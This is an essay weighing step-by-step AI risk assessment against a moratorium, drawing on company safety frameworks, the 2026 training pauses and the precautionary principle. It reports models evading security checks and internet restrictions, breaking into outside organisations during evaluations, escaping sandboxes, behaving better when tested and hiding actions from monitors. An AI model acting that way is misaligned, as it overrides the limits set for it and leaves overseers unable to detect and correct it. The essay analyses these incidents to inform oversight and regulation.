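Some hazards of AI have also appeared only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only once they suspect an infection.

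OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had passed the company's existing tests, but when staff used it internally, it got around restrictions on its internet access and evaded security checks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of a model's actions, since each action can appear harmless by itself. It then restored limited access. Staff found these problems by using the model under supervision, without releasing it to the public.

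It is harder to assess risk step by step when a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Supporters can answer that monitoring the model well in real use makes up for unrealistic tests. But a model might also behave well in everyday use and cause harm only once it had enough access to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect lies. They may be right, but developers would have to solve that problem before good behaviour could count as strong evidence of safety.

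Short's broader objection to Wildavsky was that experience is of limited use without a theory to explain it. The Comet investigators could generalise from one burst cabin because they understood why metal cracks. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a trained model behaves as it does, so a developer who corrects one failure may not know which others have the same cause.

### Surviving the first failures

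The most serious objection is that the first big failure could be irreversible, as Yudkowsky argued in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody gives a system important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

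This reply works well for clumsy systems, but not for one capable enough to behave well until it has more power. It also assumes that the system has only the access people meant to give it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, which is evidence against the view that the danger comes almost entirely from deployment.

Wildavsky's case for resilience also relied on failures happening in separate places. He thought a system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Short pointed out that this is true only if a failure in one part does not spread to its backups. The Comet airliners shared a design flaw but crashed one at a time. Copies of an AI model also share flaws, but someone who discovers how to exploit one copy can exploit them all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the worms that spread between Windows computers in the 2000s,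 and conclude that society should use many different models. This would help with flaws in a single model but not with a capability that every frontier model has.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, is more cautious about misuse. It accepts that attackers do not have to wait while businesses slowly adopt AI, and notes that in the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down major websites before defences caught up. Society recovered from those attacks, which supports the paper's general argument. But, as with the Earth's survival in the collider argument, surviving past harms cannot prove that we will survive the next one.

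Releasing an AI system to a few users first limits harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from bad medical advice. It provides little protection against harm that a single copy could do.

### Noticing harm and finding its cause

An air crash is obvious, and investigators can usually trace it to a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. By their own account, then, the premise that people will notice harms and find their cause is weaker for some AI products than for others.

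More use does not always reveal a harm sooner. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) points out that some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. If heavy use of AI tutors made children worse at reasoning as adults, for example, adding another million pupils this year would increase the number of children harmed without revealing the harm this year.

Companies can also keep incidents to themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two incidents that came to light late: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that the European duty to report such incidents has important gaps. Governments could fix this by requiring prompt reports, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. Such reports would improve safety with or without a pause.

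Wildavsky gave governments too little credit for monitoring, which a society needs in order to detect its errors and learn from them. Short argued that many apparently new hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through better monitoring, and that public health improved partly because governments paid for monitoring in advance.

### Applying old lessons to stronger systems

Even after people understand a failure, the next model may have abilities that make the lesson obsolete. For example, earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and returned to the user, but OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for a way through, and in one case found one after about an hour. Some of the apparent security around the earlier models had come from their tendency to stop. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

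The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not prove that AI will keep following the pattern of past technologies. That is correct, but it doesn't prove that a sudden change is coming either. A forecast of continuity becomes less reliable the more a new system differs from the ones people have tested.

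OpenAI has some encouraging evidence that its repairs worked. When it repeated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged the cases they missed to be minor. It also reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the weeks after it restored access. However, the repeated situations covered only failures that staff already knew about, and OpenAI judged its own results.

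The company published this account on 20 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face break-in. It had learned that persistent models need close monitoring when staff use them, but had not applied the lesson to its own evaluations. General lessons like this one should outlast corrections to a particular model's behaviour because they concern how people supervise AI, but they help only where people apply them.

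### Acting in time

A developer that discovers a danger may lose money and its lead if it stops. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage worried that OpenAI's approach would make this problem worse because he thought the company's statement favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that learns only from clear evidence of harm will learn late, and competition gives it a reason to judge the evidence unclear.

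Narayanan and Kapoor answer that competition that neglects safety is an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber also had a poor safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results.

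An official could take away Cruise's permission to operate, but an American company does not need a licence to train a frontier model, so officials have no equivalent permission to withdraw. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" in their 2026 follow-up, and blame its slow procedures and poor coordination. Their strategy requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and businesses to improve their defences, so in some ways it needs more from government than limiting a few companies would.

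Faster AI research leaves everyone less time to respond to problems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. People were still deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, and agents needed help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed. The company could therefore still slow down when it found a problem, and its pauses that summer are evidence that it sometimes does. But as agents take over more of the research, more will have changed by the time people learn a lesson that takes three months.

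### When the argument holds

Step-by-step assessment is a good way to learn about AI's risks if five conditions are met. People must be able to recover from the worst plausible failure at the next stage, and that failure must stay contained or spread slowly enough for someone to stop it. People outside the company developing the system must be able to see what happened, and the next system must be similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply. Somebody must also have the power to stop the next stage and be willing to use it.

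The time between stages matters as much as their size. A developer should wait at least as long as it takes to notice a harm, find its cause and correct it. The second Comet crashed 88 days after the first, but investigators didn't find the cause, through a water tank test, until 165 days after the first crash. Taking small steps on a regular schedule would not have solved this problem unless someone had been ready to extend the wait.

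Many current products come close to meeting these conditions. If an AI customer service agent gives wrong refunds, its owner can count the errors, switch the agent off and repay the customers. Software that helps doctors can also meet the conditions if hospitals compare its advice with what later happens to patients. An AI system that can write its own successor, or copy itself to computers its developer does not control, fails the condition that people can recover. Developers would need good evidence that such a system is contained before running a trial, because the trial itself could cause a disaster.

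## Step-by-step assessment at AI companies and its record

The largest AI companies already assess risk in stages and publish the rules they say they follow, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by late 2025. Their conduct since publishing them is the best available evidence on whether developers act on the dangers they find.

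### From a dangerous ability to a safety case

A company first names an ability that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of that ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. Since nobody can measure the harm before it happens, the company chooses a test score to stand for the threshold and a second measure of how well the safeguards work.

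In an invented example, a company sets its threshold at solving 40% of a set of hacking tasks and requires safeguards to block 99% of misuse attempts for any model that reaches it. If a new model solves 45% of the tasks and its safeguards block only 90% of attempts, the company should hold the model back until the safeguards improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The timing of tests matters for the same reason. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically planned to test during training, before deployment and after deployment, and to draw out everything the model could do.

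The company must then make a safety case for continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this method to safety-critical industries. A frontier AI developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Lack of ability is the easiest to test, but a developer can no longer argue it once the model has crossed the threshold. The developer must then rely on the strength of the safeguards or the model's good behaviour, and both are hard to establish if the model can recognise a test.

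### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near Critical, the framework's top cybersecurity level. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

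On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Staff had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is how a threshold with a safety margin should work.

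The proof took another 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

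OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, a level OpenAI had never before assigned to a model. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough, and it decided against its own commercial interest.

OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but the evidence for this is more mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and added opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol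 took these opportunities in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is weaker evidence because it often recognises tests.

OpenAI released Astra that month but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI followed its own procedure in order, but it had also written the threshold, run the main tests, built the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

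### Promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Other companies wrote similar conditions. METR compared the first three such policies and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace for everybody, and the developer that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. The company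 committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, and the organisers of the 2023 letter had a similar worry when they asked for a shared pause. But the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue when the race is close, which is when rivals are most tempted to cut corners. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

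Transformer's headline was wrong as a forecast, because companies, including Anthropic, voluntarily paused several times over the following months. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a promise but not to using its discretion well.

### How graders scored the frameworks

In the same study, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, provides the most detailed grading of the frameworks. Six of its staff scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. For each company on each criterion (780 pairs in all), the graders gave a score, quoted the framework, explained their reasons and suggested an improvement.

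Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between best practice and the median was widest for governance (75% against 20%), perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. It was narrowest for risk analysis (39% against 17%), where even the best frameworks are weak.

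In their frameworks, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause in development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that had no measurement attached. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without saying in advance what these would be, and for loss of control most described open research questions. An outsider cannot use such a framework to predict when the company will stop, or to prove afterwards that it should have done so.

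Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their frameworks when revising them, without clearly explaining why.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The graders acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They took their ideal framework largely from earlier work by SaferAI's own Siméon Campos, so someone with a different ideal might rank the companies differently. The study also predates the events of 2026. But the criticism of vague language does not depend much on the exact scores, because anyone can check the quotations.

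### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed important work in the second half of 2026. On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The other main cases were these:

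| Halt | What led to it | What stopped | How long | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger training environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment |
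| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Testing the defences and repairing the weaknesses |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | A public release planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
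| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company raised its own standard | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Better alignment and better protection of the model's weights |

The August halt was costly, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Automatic detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This commitment to stop is far more definite than the ones the SaferAI graders found, although it applies to a single run rather than to a whole line of models.

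OpenAI resumed the largest run ten days after saying that it needed more evidence of alignment. In its post about the restart, it named the new safety and security requirements for the training environment and reported encouraging results from alignment tests of Astra. It did not say whether these results were the evidence it had been waiting for, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met its condition or relaxed it.

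In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI's security staff had taken days to notice the attack on Hugging Face. At least in detection speed, the company had learned from its mistake, and the evidence comes from a real escape rather than a replay of an old one.

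Before ending its September pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which leaves open whether they could do it with some effort.

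OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported finding several new weaknesses inside OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

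OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the next version had failed to do this reliably in internal tests. Developers cannot assume that such an improvement will carry over from one model to its close successor. But the procedure worked in this case, because OpenAI found the problem before release and held the model back. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back and gave no release date.

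Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a company stopping before anything went wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay did not follow any incident or credible concern about one. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still not good enough in January.

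Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted it even though its revised policy treats such a close race as a reason not to pause. That counts in the company's favour, but Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

These cases support the claim that AI companies can stop, which critics of self-regulation sometimes doubt. They give less support to the claim that companies stop because a threshold has been reached. Both of OpenAI's pauses in training followed incidents, as did Anthropic's in the summer, although the result of Astra's tests contributed to the August pause. Only the shelved release and the November delay came before any known harm. In every case, the companies themselves decided whether to halt, for how long, and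 whether they had met the conditions for resuming. The halts were also short. Six weeks is less than a quarter of what the 2023 letter asked for. The public can count only the pauses that companies announce, not the times they should have stopped but did not.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case by the later decision to deploy a system, but by then a dangerous model may have spent months in training and testing. The attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both happened during training or testing.

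The word "continue" matters because staff can test intermediate versions during a training run and stop if the argument no longer holds. Before the run begins, the developer has no model to test and can base its argument only on earlier models and the security of the training environment. Testing during the run partly addresses the problem that people discover a model's abilities only after they have started to build it.

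The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documents should cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit their tests. They would measure how often a model recognises a test, and stop the run if that rate reached a set level. The automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from the people who monitor that reasoning. Developers would store records of agents' actions where nobody could alter them, and a serious alert would automatically pause the run and call a member of staff.

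OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or a company's use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI had widened the approach and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

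*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman said safety cases and monitoring have significant costs and that progress should be slower than it could be. OpenAI later complained that its pause had put it at a disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability.

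### Who checks the companies

OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, who will have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have started work. The blogger thezvi praised the commitment but wrote that neither company lets evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can still find problems a company has missed, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, but they cannot order the company to stop.

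Some company leaders see no need for anyone else to have that power. Huamani quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that market forces make new laws unnecessary. OpenAI's experience is evidence against their arguments. The company had good reason to avoid breaking into another company's servers, yet its staff saw warnings for two months and let the evaluations continue.

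The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict the model's sale in Europe or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models pose the greatest risks can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU a safety framework that meets set criteria. These powers are strongest over models on sale in Europe, but the incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 happened while American companies were training and testing models on their own systems.

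California's law, SB 53, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of AI. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law may reward the vague language that the graders criticised, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to little. The law does not require an independent audit. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May showing how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate document for the Californian law, and thezvi suspects that companies will write one version for regulators and use another for their real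 decisions.

The White House accord of September 2026 has more signatories but no legal force. Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord would not oblige a company to stop training if its auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Amodei's proposed law would impose that obligation, but Congress has not passed it.

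## The argument for stopping until safety is shown

An American company can train a frontier model without first showing anyone that it will be safe. Supporters of a moratorium want to reverse this. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some possible outcomes of advanced AI, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, are irreversible.
2. The chance of such an outcome is not negligible, and nobody has shown that it is below an acceptable limit.
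3. No test reliably gives warning before a dangerous system exists.
4. Society can recover most of what it loses by waiting.
5. So anyone who wants to proceed must first show that it is safe.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The fourth is true at best of society as a whole, since a cure that arrives ten years late does not help the people who died in the meantime. If all four are true, people can later repair the damage from a mistaken pause, but the damage from mistakenly going ahead might be irreparable.

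### The draft agreement's reasoning

The fullest current statement of this argument accompanies the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted attacks and even wars over AI. They want a halt mainly because AI systems could permanently take power away from people. Nobody can write a goal into a trained model by hand or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

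Advocates of a moratorium argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison of stakes is fair, but the reactor figures come from engineering analysis, however imperfect, while the 10% comes from surveys and personal estimates.

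Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to wait and pause later, when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues give four reasons against waiting:

- Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so a limit set close to the danger may turn out to be too high.
- Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.
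- More AI chips will be in more places, and inspectors will find it harder to locate them all.
- Governments that come to see AI as decisive for their security may build secret facilities, which probably do not exist yet.

OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports the first two reasons. The company's tests detected the Critical hacking ability, but by then the model existed and the company had to tighten security around it in a hurry. The warning still came before the public release, which was early enough for that kind of ability but would be too late for a system that could escape from its developer during the tests.

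Better training methods also weaken a limit on compute every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations (the treaty's upper limit) would now produce roughly what 3 × 10^24 produced when they wrote. In a little more than four years, a developer could do with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24, and a run of that size is below the level at which the treaty requires any monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea.

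Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last a long time because they do not know how hard the problem is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend a short one. Some researchers hope for a short pause in which AI systems work out how to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that the early systems may not be good enough at this research, and that systems that are good enough may be too dangerous to build. This is a reason not to count on the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

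In practice, their position is closer than their treaty suggests to that of people who would pause later. They know that neither the United States nor China would sign the treaty today, so they propose introducing it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures between countries. Someone who wants only the option of a later pause could support those early stages too.

### How likely catastrophe has to be

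Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take a much more confident view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. If they are right, it hardly matters who bears the burden of proof, because near-certain death is reason enough to stop without any special principle.

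But the book's conclusion depends on four claims: that training would give such a system harmful goals, that nobody would notice in time, that it would try to take control, and that it would succeed. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%. That is far from certain, but most people would still refuse to let anyone build the system. The recommendation to stop could therefore be right even if the book is overconfident about extinction.

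*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that most experts who warn of extinction say its probability is unclear, so nobody can dismiss the possibility. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% put the chance below 10%, though not necessarily at zero.

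A person can also favour stopping without settling on a probability of catastrophe. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to Amodei's description of his opponents as believing AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity, and bases his own argument on consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a company takes such a gamble. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life, although he cites no survey.

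Haggstrom's condition could permit high-risk development if the public accepted the risk, and could forbid low-risk development if the public didn't, so it doesn't replace evidence of safety. But it gives people who distrust every risk estimate a separate reason to object when a few executives decide for everyone.

### The argument from ruin

Even a small risk becomes serious if people take it many times. Suppose each new generation of frontier models carries the same chance p of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody recovers, and that the generations are independent. People survive one generation with probability 1 − p, and they reach the next one only if they survived the last. The chance of surviving n generations is therefore

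(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 50, the chance of surviving all 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The chance of ruin is therefore about 39.5%, even though each step carries a risk of only 1%. After 69 steps, ruin is about as likely as survival. To keep the total risk over 50 steps below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be below about 1 in 5,000.

Averages can hide this. A gambler might stake everything on each bet, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing it all. After 50 bets, the average outcome is about 71 times the original stake, yet almost 40% of such gamblers have nothing left. An investor could reasonably back many separate gamblers, because the winners' gains would more than cover the losers' losses, but humanity is in the position of a single gambler.

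The formula assumes that the risk never changes, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about:

| Risk per step, starting at 1% | Chance of surviving 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Halves at every step | 98% |
| Stays at 1% | 60.5% |
| Grows by a twentieth at every step | 12% |

People who favour step-by-step assessment expect something like the first row, because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer. Supporters of a moratorium fear the last row, because each system is also more capable than the one before. The calculation does not establish which group is right, but it shows that a constant 1% risk is not acceptable over a long series, so developers who want to continue need evidence that the risk is falling.

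A pause stops people from taking further steps but does not itself reduce p. When it ends, they face the same series of steps unless somebody has used the time to make each one safer.

### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, found it in at least fourteen international documents, with conflicting meanings.

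In its weak form, the precautionary principle is that governments should not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein considers this sensible and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

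The strong form moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity that threatens health or the environment. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, written by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is an example. Some versions go further and forbid the activity until science shows that it will not cause harm. PauseAI's demand for proof of safety has this form.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later defended a version limited to catastrophes, giving three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an unlikely event can be. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, a situation Knight called uncertainty. All three reasons apply to AI, but the first two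 show only that governments are likely to do too little, not that they should halt development.

Ranking these versions by strength can be misleading. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 article that takes its examples from precautions in navigation, argues that precautionary practices are too different to compare on one scale. Proposals for AI support this. A developer that sets its capability threshold below the level it fears is leaving a margin of safety, while a treaty that bans large training runs is a prohibition. Someone could want a very wide margin and still oppose the prohibition.

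Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it may pose a risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, and from the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Their starting point is contestable, since lawyers have long disagreed about whether the precautionary principle binds states at all. The duty they describe is to regulate, and a government might fulfil it with licences and inspections instead of a moratorium.

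### Does precaution also forbid the pause?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it "leads in no direction at all". Almost every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids every choice, including doing nothing. If a government bans nuclear power, for example, electricity companies may burn more coal. If it demands very long trials for new drugs, it protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. Read and Burnham's *Risky Business* describes how the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the principle to rule against genetically modified crops. But Sunstein notes that such crops might save lives by making food cheaper and healthier.

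He thinks people find the principle useful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they tend to see nature as harmless and new technology as the source of danger.

Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid training frontier models, because they might cause extinction. It would also forbid a pause, because a pause might delay medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form as a rule about who has to supply evidence of safety, which requires companies to study the risks of what they make. This rule gives clear guidance, because a court or regulator can say who bears the burden without first comparing every risk. But it does so by treating existing risks differently from new ones, and Sunstein would ask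 what justifies the difference.

The catastrophe-only form avoids much of the problem. Slower economic growth and delayed products are losses but not catastrophes, so under it they cannot outweigh a risk of extinction. But a pause may also lead to catastrophe. A secret project could build superintelligence with less care, or a government could abuse the powers it needs to enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues accept both possibilities, and admit that leaders might have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of ending the agreement.

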